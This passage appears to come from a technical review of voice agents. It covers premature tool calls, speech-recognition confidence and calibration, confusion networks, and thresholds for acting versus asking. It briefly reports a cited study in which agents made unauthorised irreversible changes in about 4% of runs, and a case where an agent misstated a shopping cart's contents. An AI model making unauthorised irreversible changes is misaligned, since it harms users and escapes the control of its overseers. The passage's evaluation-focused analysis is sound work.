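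Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections are hard for every agent. Their figures support this for the four lowest-scoring agents, but GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live 2.5 did about as well on corrections as on everything else. Both had slightly more trouble with pauses, which can make an unfinished request sound complete.

In one recording, the speaker changed a flight search from Rome to Milan and from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome, calling its tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished, and it got both the city and the date right.

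The cascade also searched for Rome, although it called its tool 1.79 seconds after the speaker had finished. Lin and colleagues say this happened because Whisper had already finalised the first part of the sentence, so the correction never reached the language model. If they are right, a pause before the tool call protects a cascade only if the language model also receives the complete transcript.

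A search for flights to the wrong city does no harm if the agent searches again. Other tools in the test can book tickets, change the account used to pay a bill, or send an exchange to a new address, and an early call to one of those would be an unintended action. The paper doesn't report how many of the early calls were to tools that make changes like these.

### Starting tool calls while the user is still speaking

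Some designers now start tool calls early on purpose. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two language models. While the user is talking, the first model reads the latest partial transcript every half second and can call any tool for which it has enough information. When the user stops, the second model receives the full transcript and the tool results so far. It is supposed to reuse the results that still apply, ignore the rest and make any missing calls.

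On Lin and colleagues' recordings, the new agent started its first correct tool call an average of 4.4 seconds before the user stopped speaking, while three ordinary cascades started theirs 2.5 to 3.5 seconds after. The new agent began its final answer 4.4 seconds after the user stopped, compared with 8.1 seconds for the fastest of those cascades.

The agent did not become more accurate. It completed 65% of the tasks, while the three cascades that waited completed 63%, 67% and 75%. These scores can't be compared with the ones in the table above, because Zhang and colleagues used newer models and a different judge.

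Suppose a user says "send a package to fifty Oak Street, sorry, fifteen", and the first model orders a delivery to number fifty before it processes the correction. The outcome depends on how far that tool call has progressed.

- If the model is still writing the call, or the call is waiting or running, the new words do not stop it. The software cancels unfinished work only when the user stops speaking. Even then, cancelling the task inside the agent may not recall a request that the delivery company has already accepted.
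- If the call has finished, its result stays on record. The second model's instructions give priority to the user's final words, so it should now order a delivery to number fifteen. But nothing automatically reverses the first order, and the user may end up with two parcels on the way.

The published instructions for the two models contain no separate rule for write actions. They require the first model to check that the words so far support each value, and "fifty" passes that check until the correction arrives.

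Zhang and colleagues report a case in which a user asked for a coffee maker and the agent put one costing $99.99 in the cart before it had heard the full budget of $50. The agent then found one for $40 and told the user it had added the cheaper one, but gave the cart total as $99.99. The second search was correct, but the first coffee maker was still in the cart. In 4% of the recordings, the agent similarly made a correct call but still relied on wrong or outdated results in its final answer.

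In another of their results, the agent made a corrected call before the end of speech in 12 of the 17 recordings (70.6%) where users changed their minds. This is less impressive than it looks, because a recording counts towards that figure only if the agent had first made a call that didn't match the final request. So in at least 12 recordings, the agent had already acted on words that the user later took back. That is a reasonable trade-off for a faster search, but a bad one for a payment. Designers could let the agent start lookups early and hold back write actions until the request is complete, though this would make those actions somewhat slower.

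### Why a wrong order still counts after the agent cancels it

Whether test results show early mistakes depends on the scoring. Ray et al. and Bogavelli et al. both compare the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. If an agent changes an address to 50 Oak Street, hears the user object and changes it to 15, the final database may show no sign of the mistake. The scoring in *Heartbeat Thinking* has a similar gap. It doesn't allow wrong or extra tool calls by the second model, but it doesn't apply this rule to calls the first model makes while the user is speaking.

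Ivry and colleagues propose a stricter method, called TRACE after its five steps: task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects. A tester writes down the goal and the prohibited actions, then runs the same agent on an original recording and on an altered copy. In their example, silence replaces the word "fifteen" in the copy. The tester records separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it did anything prohibited. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal without doing anything prohibited.

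| What the agent does | Correct order at the end | Prohibited action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the number and orders correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks for the missing number, then orders correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orders to the wrong address, then cancels and reorders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks for the missing number, but the user gives up | No | No | No |
| Guesses the missing number and happens to be right | Yes | Yes | No |

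Treating the cancelled order strictly makes sense because the cancellation depends on luck. The user has to notice the mistake, and the delivery company has to accept the cancellation before the driver arrives. An agent that relies on users to catch its wrong orders will sooner or later send a parcel to a stranger, and checking only the final state would not reveal that risk. The lucky guess also counts as a failure because the next guess may be wrong.

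Ivry and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up results for ten recordings. With the original recordings, all ten conversations end with the correct order, but one includes a wrong order that the agent later cancels, so the success rate is 90%. With the number removed, eight end with the correct order, but two of those rely on a guess, so the success rate is 60%. A tester who looked only at the final orders would see a drop of 20 percentage points instead of 30, and would think the agent was flawless on the original recordings.

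One objection to this yes-or-no scoring is that a wrong order cancelled within seconds gets the same score as one delivered to a stranger. To measure the harm its errors cause, a company would also need to record how serious each one was. Keeping the two results separate helps a little, because an agent that annoys users into giving up needs different fixes from one that sends parcels to the wrong house.

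TRACE is still a proposal, and Ivry and colleagues have not yet reported results from real agents. In their worked example, the user's reply to a question is always clear. A real caller on a noisy street would repeat "fifteen" over the same noise, and the agent could mishear it again.

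## How a recogniser's uncertainty can reach the agent

An agent can ask about a doubtful house number only if it has some sign of the doubt. The recogniser often has one. Before it wrote "send a package to fifty Oak Street", it may have given "fifteen" almost the same probability as "fifty". In the simplest cascade, the language model receives only the winning text, which would be the same if the recogniser had been certain.

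### What the top transcript leaves out

Many recognisers choose words by beam search. They keep several partial transcripts, extend each by one piece of a word at a time, and drop the lowest-scoring ones as they go. The transcripts that remain at the end form an N-best list.

*Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara, 2026) compared the first transcript in each list with the most accurate one.

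| Recogniser | Speech | WER, first transcript | WER, best in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Audiobooks | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Audiobooks with noise | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Meetings | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| Whisper small | Audiobooks | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | Audiobooks with noise | 76.9% | 75.6% |

For Whisper large-v3, the best transcripts in the lists had 28% to 43% fewer errors than the first ones. These figures are upper limits, because Li and colleagues used the correct text to find the best transcript, and a working agent doesn't have that text. The last row shows that a list is almost useless when the recogniser has failed to pick up the speech at all.

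The gain is smaller for the details that end up in a tool call. *Joint Contextual Modeling for ASR Correction and Language Understanding* (Weng, Miryala and colleagues, 2020) used conversations with a restaurant-information system, with ten candidate transcripts for each utterance. Always picking the best candidate cut WER from 30.0% to 19.8%. The score for extracting details such as the type of food rose from 81.0 to 85.8, compared with 98.9 on the correct text. A perfect choice from the list therefore recovered only about a quarter of the points lost to recognition errors.

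### How recognisers compute confidence

A confidence score usually starts from the probabilities the recogniser already calculates. At each step it gives every possible piece of a word, called a token, a raw score. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

If "fifty" has a raw score of 3, "fifteen" has 1 and nothing else is in contention, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

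Long words contain several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities into one score for the word. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, use the average. If the recogniser splits "fifteen" into "fif" at 0.98 and "teen" at 0.50, the average is 0.74, the minimum is 0.50 and the product is 0.49. The average is higher because it includes the near-certain "fif", so it makes the uncertainty about "teen" harder to detect. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports that the minimum and the product both worked better than the average on Whisper's probabilities.

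Another approach measures entropy, which depends on how the probability is spread over all the candidates:

entropy = −sum of P × log₂ P

If the recogniser gives "fifty" and "fifteen" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "fifty" 0.5 and 50 other words 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits. The top probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the agent could ask "fifteen or fifty?" only in the first, because in the second no single alternative to "fifty" is likely.

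The third approach is to train a separate estimator. Developers run the recogniser on recordings with known transcripts, label each word it produced as right or wrong, and train a small model to predict the label from the recogniser's internal numbers.

### Why the scores run too high

Training rewards a recogniser for putting as much probability as possible on the right token, but doesn't directly reward it for being right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.8. Jia and Van hamme also attribute the mismatch between probability and accuracy to the preference for likely text and the way beam search discards alternatives. In the earlier "Oat Street" example, the recogniser would choose the common street name and give it a high probability even though the sound matched the rare one better.

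*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested a medium-sized Whisper model with noise shaped to resemble speech. It classed a token as overconfident if it was wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7. Overconfident tokens made up 5.0% of the total when the speech was three to ten times as powerful as the noise, and 11.1% when the noise was about 3 to 63 times as powerful as the speech. The first condition is ordinary, while the second is harsher than most phone calls. The counts exclude obvious hallucinations, some of which may also have had high probabilities.

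The scores' reliability was fairly stable in moderate noise. Word error rate began to rise quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but the scores' reliability did not drop sharply until the noise was roughly three to ten times as powerful as the speech. Between those noise levels, Whisper made more mistakes but also gave lower probabilities to many of them.

Some confidence scores are too low. A token that ranks second at its step can't have a probability above 0.5, since the first-ranked token has at least as much. Beam search may still choose it because the whole sentence scores better with it. A recogniser can therefore transcribe "fifteen" correctly but give it a confidence of 0.4.

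### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a tester groups words by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of words that were right. These are invented results for 100 words:

| Confidence | Words | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 80 | 0.98 | 76 (95%) | 3 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 0.80 | 9 (60%) | 20 points |
| Below 0.7 | 5 | 0.50 | 1 (20%) | 30 points |

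The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of words:

ECE = 0.80 × 3 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.9 points

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group, here 30 points. Most words in a good transcript are easy, so they dominate the expected calibration error (ECE). The MCE is more informative for an agent because doubtful words tend to fall in the small, low-confidence groups.

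Well-calibrated confidence scores may still fail to separate correct words from incorrect ones. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right could give every word a confidence of 0.95. Its calibration would be perfect, but the scores would be no use for deciding which words to question. The usual measure of how well scores separate the two groups is ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

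Whisper's raw probabilities are mediocre at separating right tokens from wrong ones. Huo and colleagues found an equal error rate of about 25% even in mild noise, so a cut-off that misses a quarter of the wrong tokens also flags a quarter of the right ones. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, that cut-off flags about 38 of them and 238 right ones, so about six out of seven warnings are false.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to improve calibration. It divides the raw scores by a number greater than 1 before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 changes the scores for "fifty" and "fifteen" from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, and their probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The order stays the same, so the transcript doesn't change.

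Huo and colleagues applied this only to tokens that a small classifier had marked as probably overconfident. In the loudest noise, the ECE fell from 8.6 to 3.6 points and the share of overconfident tokens fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, so the scores were better calibrated on average but not much better at picking out the wrong word.

### Familiar and unfamiliar speech

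Jia and Van hamme's July 2026 study shows how much a confidence score depends on the speech it comes from. Their trained estimator uses five numbers for each word: the word's score, the lowest rank any of its tokens had, the total scores of the words before and after it, and its number of tokens. The estimator has only about 400 parameters and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance, so its computing demands are no obstacle to using it.

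Researchers trained a recogniser on audiobooks, then tested it on other audiobooks and on Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers. They used only the speakers with US accents. Its WER was 4.6% on the test audiobooks and 45.8% on Common Voice.

| Speech | Source of confidence | ECE | MCE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Raw probabilities | 1.7 | 17.9 | 0.93 |
| Audiobooks | Estimator trained on audiobooks | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.90 |
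| Common Voice | Raw probabilities | 23.8 | 47.2 | 0.79 |
| Common Voice | Estimator trained on audiobooks | 18.6 | 32.8 | 0.78 |
| Common Voice | Estimator trained on Common Voice | 2.3 | 12.2 | 0.89 |

On familiar speech, the raw probabilities were close to correct on average, and the estimator mostly helped with the worst group of words. On unfamiliar speech, the raw probabilities were off by 24 points on average. The estimator trained on audiobooks removed only about a fifth of that error. Training it on 20,000 Common Voice recordings removed about nine-tenths, without changing the recogniser.

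A company therefore can't assume that a supplier's confidence scores will be reliable for its own callers. It needs transcribed recordings of those callers to check the scores, and more recordings to train an estimator. The scores may also be least reliable for the people whose speech recognisers get wrong most often, since their speech is often unlike the training data. Jia and Van hamme did not compare groups of speakers, so this is an inference.

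Their recogniser makes far more errors on recordings like these than the best commercial ones do. A better recogniser would probably show a smaller gap, but some speech will be unfamiliar to it too.

A word that the recogniser left out has no confidence score of this kind, so Jia and Van hamme excluded dropped words from their tests. If "don't cancel my order" becomes "cancel my order", all three remaining words can have high and justified confidence scores.

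### Competing transcripts

A low score on "fifty" tells the agent that the number is doubtful, but not what else it might be. An N-best list does:

1. send a package to fifty Oak Street
2. send a package to fifteen Oak Street
3. send a package to fifty Oat Street

Long requests quickly fill such a list with variations that don't matter, such as "the package" for "a package". A word confusion network avoids the repetition by listing the candidates at each position. For the last three words of the request, with invented probabilities, it could look like this:

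| Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| fifty 0.52 | Oak 0.85 | Street 0.97 |
| fifteen 0.48 | Oat 0.15 | Straight 0.03 |

These six words can form eight transcripts. If the choices at different positions are independent, multiplying the word probabilities along each path gives "fifty Oak Street" a probability of 0.43 and "fifteen Oak Street" 0.40.

A language model can read the network as ordinary text with a mark between the alternatives: "send a package to fifty|fifteen Oak|Oat Street|Straight". Removing every candidate below 0.3 leaves "send a package to fifty|fifteen Oak Street". The model could then check the caller's saved addresses for a match or, if it doesn't have them, ask about the number. The first transcript alone would not show that the number was uncertain.

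Before large language models, researchers trained models specifically to read word confusion networks. *Jointly Encoding Word Confusion Network and Dialogue Context with BERT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gave rival words the same position number in the sentence and fed their probabilities into the model's attention calculation. Its model scored 87.9 for identifying the user's intent and details in restaurant requests. An older model scored 84.1 using only the top transcript and 98.6 using correct text.

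Most of that gain came from starting with BERT, a pretrained language model, and from giving the model access to what the system had just said. Without these, Liu and colleagues' model scored 85.9. Removing the probabilities lowered its score from 87.9 to 87.2. An older model using confusion networks scored 85.0, about the same as one using ten transcripts (85.1).

### Giving confusion networks to language models

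*Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (Everson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the text format described above on language models with no special training for it. The models classified 809 requests for flight information and answered 4,800 spoken questions about written passages. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, the largest model tested. Its prompt included one worked example for the questions about passages and none for the flight requests.

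| Input | Flight requests classified correctly | Questions answered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 88.1% | 47.9% |
| Best transcript in the list | 86.0% | 45.1% |
| Confusion network, candidates above 0.3 | 85.0% | 44.7% |
| Top transcript | 84.6% | 43.0% |

The gain on flight requests is about three requests, which could easily be chance. The gain on questions is more convincing. It is about 80 extra correct answers and closes most of the gap to the best transcript in the list.

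The format also lowered accuracy in some cases. Without a worked example, GPT-3.5 answered 36.5% of the questions exactly from the top transcript but at most 35.3% from any version of the network. When the prompt neither explained the separator nor removed unlikely words, the score fell as low as 21.0%. BLOOMZ-3B, a much smaller model, did worse with networks even when given an example. GPT-3.5 also did better with the top transcript once more than about 70% of the words in a question were wrong.

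Two questions show why the results were mixed. One recogniser transcript began "one was his article published", and the network included the correct "when" as an alternative, which led to the right answer. Another transcript, "what do these teachers not do", was already correct, but the network version had "knocked" where "not" belonged, and GPT-3.5 got the answer wrong.

The text format also handles negations badly because it cannot show that a word may not have been spoken. A full confusion network can include "no word" as a candidate, for example "don't" at 0.4 and no word at 0.6. Everson and colleagues deleted these empty candidates because their format could not represent them. "Don't" would pass their cut-off of 0.3, so the language model would receive "don't cancel my order" as if "don't" were certain.

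These results are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, which are probably better at following an unusual format. But nobody in the work cited here has given a confusion network to a current agent and counted its wrong tool calls.

Networks have also become harder to get. Huo and colleagues point out that recognisers like Whisper do not produce the lattices (graphs of possible word sequences) that older software used to build them. A developer can still make a rough network from an N-best list by lining up the transcripts word by word, as Weng and colleagues did. Their best combination used such a network to correct the transcript, then extracted the intent and details from the corrected version. It got 18.5% of requests wrong, compared with 21.4% for the top transcript.

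### Correcting the transcript with a language model

Recent work more often uses the recogniser's candidate transcripts (the N-best list) to produce a better transcript, which then goes to the agent as plain text. The model that makes the correction may choose from the list or rewrite the text freely. Free rewriting can recover a word that appears in no candidate, but it can also add a word the speaker never said.

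Li and colleagues tested six recognisers on several kinds of speech, 39 combinations in all. Their method re-ranked each N-best list with a language model's probabilities, which they stored in advance to save time. The best version for each combination reduced errors in 28 of the 39. With Whisper small, the average reduction was about eight percentage points.

Stronger recognisers gained much less. Whisper large-v3's WER on audiobooks rose from 4.34% without correction to between 4.45% and 4.67% with it, whether Li and colleagues used their own method or language models trained for correction. The trained models also raised Whisper base's WER on meetings from 42.7% to about 64%, even though they had to choose from the recogniser's own list of candidates. These models had been trained on audiobooks, not meetings. A company with a good recogniser should therefore test a correction step on its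 own calls before adding it.

Correction also tends to replace a rare correct word with a common wrong one. Suppose the user wants Oat Street, and the recogniser gives "Oat" a probability of 0.55 and "Oak" 0.45. If the language model assigns "Oak Street" a hundred times the probability of "Oat Street", combining the two makes "Oak" the winner by about 80 to 1. Even if the language model's score has only a tenth of the weight, which reduces its ratio from 100 to 1.6, "Oak" still wins.

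Word error rate (WER) can improve while the extraction of details gets worse. Li and colleagues report total error rates, so they don't show how often this happened in their tests. Weng and colleagues come closer because they also scored the extraction of details. A simple language model trained on restaurant conversations cut WER from 30.0% to 28.0%, but the extraction score fell from 81.0 to 79.5. A larger model cut WER to 26.8% and left the extraction score almost unchanged, at 81.3. Models trained to recognise the most accurate candidate transcript, instead of the most probable sentence, improved both WER and the extraction score.

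A correcting model's preference for likely words can help when the model has context. With access to the caller's address book, it may rightly change "Oat" to "Oak". But the address book will mislead it if the caller is sending a parcel somewhere new or replacing an old address. A safer design would keep the original transcript beside the corrected one, so the agent can detect when a correction has changed a name or number.

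### Keeping track over several turns

Having the user repeat a request helps only if the agent combines the recogniser's two outputs sensibly. Suppose the recogniser writes "fifty", the agent asks for the number again, and the recogniser writes "fifteen". An agent that receives only the top transcript each time might treat the second as a correction, which is reasonable if the recogniser misheard the first answer but wrong if it misheard the second.

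Older dialogue systems accounted for the recogniser's uncertainty by keeping a probability for each thing the user might want. Researchers modelled the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the user's goal is "partially observable" because the system has only noisy evidence of it. *POMDP-Based Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems* (Young, Gašić, Thomson and Williams, 2013) reviews this work.

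The system's probabilities for the possible goals are its belief. After each new utterance, it multiplies the old probability of each goal by how well the new sound fits that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new belief ∝ P(new sound | goal) × old belief

The probabilities from the confusion network above serve as the first belief. The second hearing is also noisy, but the sound fits "fifteen" twice as well as "fifty".

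| House number | Old belief | Fit of the second hearing | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.156 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.65 |

The system now slightly favours 15. A third hearing with the same fit would raise its probability to 0.79. The system can therefore accumulate weak evidence without treating any one transcript as correct. The full method also moves a little probability from each goal to the others before every update, to allow for users who change their minds.

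The arithmetic is valid only if the hearings are independent. If the caller's accent makes the recogniser mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", it will probably repeat the mistake on the second hearing. Swapping the two fits in the table raises the belief in 50 from 0.52 to 0.68, so asking again makes the system more confident in the wrong number. Steady background noise can have the same effect.

A second difficulty is that the update requires the probability of the sound given the words, while a confidence score is closer to the probability of the words given the sound. The score already includes the recogniser's bias towards likely text, so using it directly counts that bias again at every turn. A common street name would then gain on a rare one each time the caller repeated the name.

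The number of possible goals also grows quickly. With 100 house numbers, 50 streets and seven delivery days, there are 35,000 combinations. The older systems kept this manageable by grouping goals that the conversation had not yet distinguished, or by tracking each detail separately, which here takes only 157 probabilities. Designers had to list the possible details in advance. The POMDP also included a method for using a belief to choose an action, such as asking again or placing the order, by weighing the likely consequences of each.

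A language model agent usually has the conversation history as text instead of a table of beliefs. This lets it handle requests no designer listed and use earlier turns flexibly, but the history contains no probabilities unless the developer adds them. A developer could keep a small belief table for a few critical values, such as the address and the amount, and let a language model handle the rest. No study cited here tests that combination with a current agent.

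### Uncertainty in audio-native agents

An audio-native agent doesn't have to produce a transcript, so there may be no transcribed words to assign confidence scores to. The model calculates probabilities for the tokens it generates, including those in a tool call. But a low probability for `address="50 Oak Street"` could mean that the number was hard to hear, that more than one tool fitted the request, or that "Oak St" was another likely way to write the address.

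In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) tested five ways to measure such a model's uncertainty. Two add up the token probabilities of ten sampled answers, one adjusting for length and the other not. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "50 Oak St" and "50 Oak Street" count as one answer, then measures how the probability is spread over the groups. A simpler version counts how often each answer appears. If six of ten sampled tool calls have 15 and four have 50, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two choices. The fifth method is to ask the model whether the recording supports its answer and take the probability of "true".

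The experiments used three open models on four tests of general audio understanding and two tests with some questions that can't be answered from the recording or are about sounds not in it. The figures are again ROC-AUC, this time for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Measure | General tests | Missing or absent sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.54–0.72 | 0.55–0.81 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.58–0.73 | 0.62–0.81 |
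| Semantic entropy | 0.67–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Counting the answers | 0.65–0.85 | 0.70–0.82 |
| The model's check of its own answer | 0.61–0.82 | 0.44–0.89 |

Comparing several answers was the most reliable method. The self-check was inconsistent. With the model Audio Flamingo 3, it scored 0.89 on unanswerable questions but 0.44, worse than guessing, on absent sounds.

These results offer only limited guidance for voice agents because the models are small, the tests mostly have fixed sets of answers, and none of the tests involves a spoken command. Sampling ten tool calls also requires extra computing and may take too long for a phone conversation. The method can't detect consistent mistakes either, because a model that misrecognises a number as "fifty" every time will give ten identical answers and appear certain.

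Kuan and colleagues also had the model describe the recording and reason step by step whenever the measurements suggested its first answer was uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 71% to 76% on one test, but lowered it from 59% to 58% on another, where reasoning made the model worse. A good uncertainty measure is therefore of little use to an agent whose fallback is no better than its first attempt.

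A model can also be confident in an answer without relying on the audio. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) cites a finding that audio models kept 60–72% of their performance when researchers removed the audio, because the questions and answer choices contained so many clues. An agent could likewise be confident about an address because it appears in the caller's record, regardless of what the caller said.

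The easiest method for a developer is to have the agent state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 95% sure you said fifteen". Evidence from text models suggests that such statements are unreliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time, which left unusual room for overconfidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy would be smaller on easy questions.

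Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the overstated confidence of two text models to a small set of components in their middle and later layers. Calibration improved substantially when they adjusted those components while the models were running. Such adjustments require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial voice service don't have. None of this work tests whether an audio-native agent can state how sure it is of a word it heard. Until someone does, developers should not rely on a percentage the agent states as a measure of its certainty.

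### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI and Google both give developers a transcript of what the user said to their audio-native agents. OpenAI's transcript comes from the separate recogniser mentioned earlier, and its *Realtime* reference, as of November 2026, advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide". The documented tool-call format has no confidence field.

Developers can ask OpenAI for the logarithms of the separate recogniser's token probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty and −0.69 means 50%. In *logprobs missing from Realtime Transcription API Responses*, a developer posted a sample in which the first token of a Vietnamese sentence has a value of −5.2, or about 0.6%. The developer was complaining that these values, which their software relied on, had stopped arriving.

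These scores may not remain available. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Transcriptions* reference limited them to the gpt-4o transcription models, which OpenAI now plans to shut down in February 2027. An August version still lists the field, but it isn't clear whether the replacement models return scores in it. One replacement, gpt-live-transcribe, preserved the most names and numbers in the comparison of 19 recognisers described earlier, so developers may have to choose between a more accurate transcript and one with scores.

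Google's interfaces expose less. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for its Gemini 3.8 Live agent, describes an input transcript as text with no confidence score. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API*, for its dedicated live recogniser, lists provisional text while the user is speaking and final text afterwards, but no scores or alternative transcripts. A developer could treat a change in the provisional text, such as from "fifty" to "fifteen", as a crude hint of uncertainty, but such changes also happen simply because the recogniser has heard more of the sentence.

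The same Google recogniser keeps every word by default, but an optional "smart" mode removes false starts and resolves the speaker's corrections, so "fifty, sorry, fifteen" should become "fifteen". This is convenient for dictation, but if the recogniser misheard the correction, the agent has no trace of the first number.

Both companies let developers supply expected words in advance. Google accepts up to 1,000 phrases but says that up to 100 usually works best. These lists can help a recogniser transcribe a rare surname or street correctly, but they don't give the agent a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty. A list that includes Oak Street but omits Oat Street could also make the recogniser more likely to transcribe "Oat Street" as "Oak Street".

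When a transcript is produced separately from the agent's own processing of the audio, even a well-calibrated confidence score for the transcript doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty. In a forum post titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer reports saying "My wifi doesn't work" to an earlier Gemini agent. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the agent responded correctly about the wifi.

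When two models process the same audio, a developer can still catch some errors by comparing the values in the tool call with those in the transcript. If the call has 50 and the transcript has "fifteen", at least one of them is wrong. Some mismatches will be false alarms, as the wifi example shows. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same burst of noise can cause both models to misrecognise "fifteen" as "fifty".

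## When to act and when to ask

Once an agent has a usable estimate of how likely "fifty" is to be right, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to place the order, ask the user, wait for more speech or stay silent.

### Fixed cut-offs

Spoken dialogue systems traditionally applied two cut-offs to the recogniser's confidence score. For example, a system might accept a value scored 0.8 or more, ask the user to confirm one between 0.4 and 0.8, and reject anything lower. If it scored a house number at 0.52, it would ask, "Fifty Oak Street, is that right?"

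A rule that applies the same confidence cut-offs to every request is easy to build and explain, but it treats a weather question and a paid delivery the same way. Even with perfect calibration, one in five values scored 0.8 is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for weather questions but not for paid deliveries. Raising the upper cut-off to 0.97 would reduce delivery errors, but users would have to confirm many harmless requests.

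Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described an alternative in 1999, using LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. LookOut compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing, which is the average value of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. How sure it had to be before acting therefore depended on the stakes. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applied the idea to speech. Its system, Quartet, estimated whether the user was paying attention to it, whether it had identified the words and understood the goal, and whether it and the user were engaged in the same activity. It then chose the response with the highest expected utility.

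In one of Paek and Horvitz's examples, a slide-show controller transcribed "Next slide please" as "Next slide Luiz" but advanced the slide anyway, because the goal was clear and the speaker was facing the camera. In another, a virtual receptionist received a badly garbled request and asked the user to repeat it. When a user kept rejecting the system's guesses, asking for confirmation again was no longer useful. After the third turn, the best choice was to suggest a remedy, such as a different microphone, or to end the conversation. These examples illustrate the design, but Paek and Horvitz don't report how often it chose correctly.

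### A threshold that depends on the stakes

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a simple version of this rule for current voice agents. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the proposed action is what the user wants.
- G is the gain from a right action.
- C is the cost of a wrong action.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of asking, such as the user's time and patience.

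If the agent acts, it gains G with probability p and loses C otherwise. If it asks, and the answer always settles the matter, it gains G minus the cost of the question:

value of acting = pG − (1 − p)C

value of asking = G − κ

Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ κ, which gives the threshold:

act if p ≥ 1 − κ/(G + C)

Acting is worthwhile only when the chance of error is at most κ/(G + C). With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the agent must be at least 85% sure if the loss from failure, C, is 1, and about 97% sure if it is 10. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore read out the forecast for the town it heard (C = 1) but ask before it sends a parcel (C = 10). The threshold rises as questions become less burdensome, so at κ = 0.1 the agent must be 95% sure even to read out the forecast.

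### When the question fails

Users sometimes give a vague answer or hang up. Latif and colleagues therefore add q, the probability that a question settles the matter, and M, the cost of staying silent when someone has made a genuine request. They assume that the agent does nothing after a failed question, so the value of asking becomes qG − (1 − q)M − κ. The new threshold is:

act if p ≥ 1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + κ)/(G + C)

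With q = 0.8 and M = 0.5, the threshold for the parcel falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. But in a voice agent, a question can also fail because the recogniser mistranscribes the answer and the agent then sends the parcel to the wrong address. If every failed question ended that way, C would replace M in the formula, and the threshold would simplify to q − κ/(G + C).

| Result of asking | Threshold, C = 1 | Threshold, C = 10 |
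|---|---|---|
| Always settles the matter | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fails one time in five, then silence | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Fails one time in five, then a wrong action | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The last row makes sense as a comparison between acting and asking, because an agent that is already 80% sure gains nothing from a question that gives the right answer 80% of the time. But such an agent should not send the parcel. At p = 0.8, acting is worth −1.2, asking is worth −1.5 and staying silent is worth −0.5, so the best choice is to stay silent or pass the call to a person. The assumption about failed questions therefore matters a great deal for actions that do serious harm when wrong, and a rule that offers only acting or asking can lead the agent to choose a bad option when staying silent would be better.

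Both outcomes occur in practice. The cascades in EVA-Bench often went silent after a short reply, which fits the assumption, but repeated mishearings of the kind described earlier can lead to a wrong action instead. Evidence from text agents also suggests that asking doesn't make the next action safe. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated tasks at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each permitted kind of step from the same state, and then let it finish the task alone. The agent went on to make an unauthorised irreversible change in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible action. The comparison is rough because an irreversible action was possible at far fewer points.

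### Hearing the words correctly is not enough

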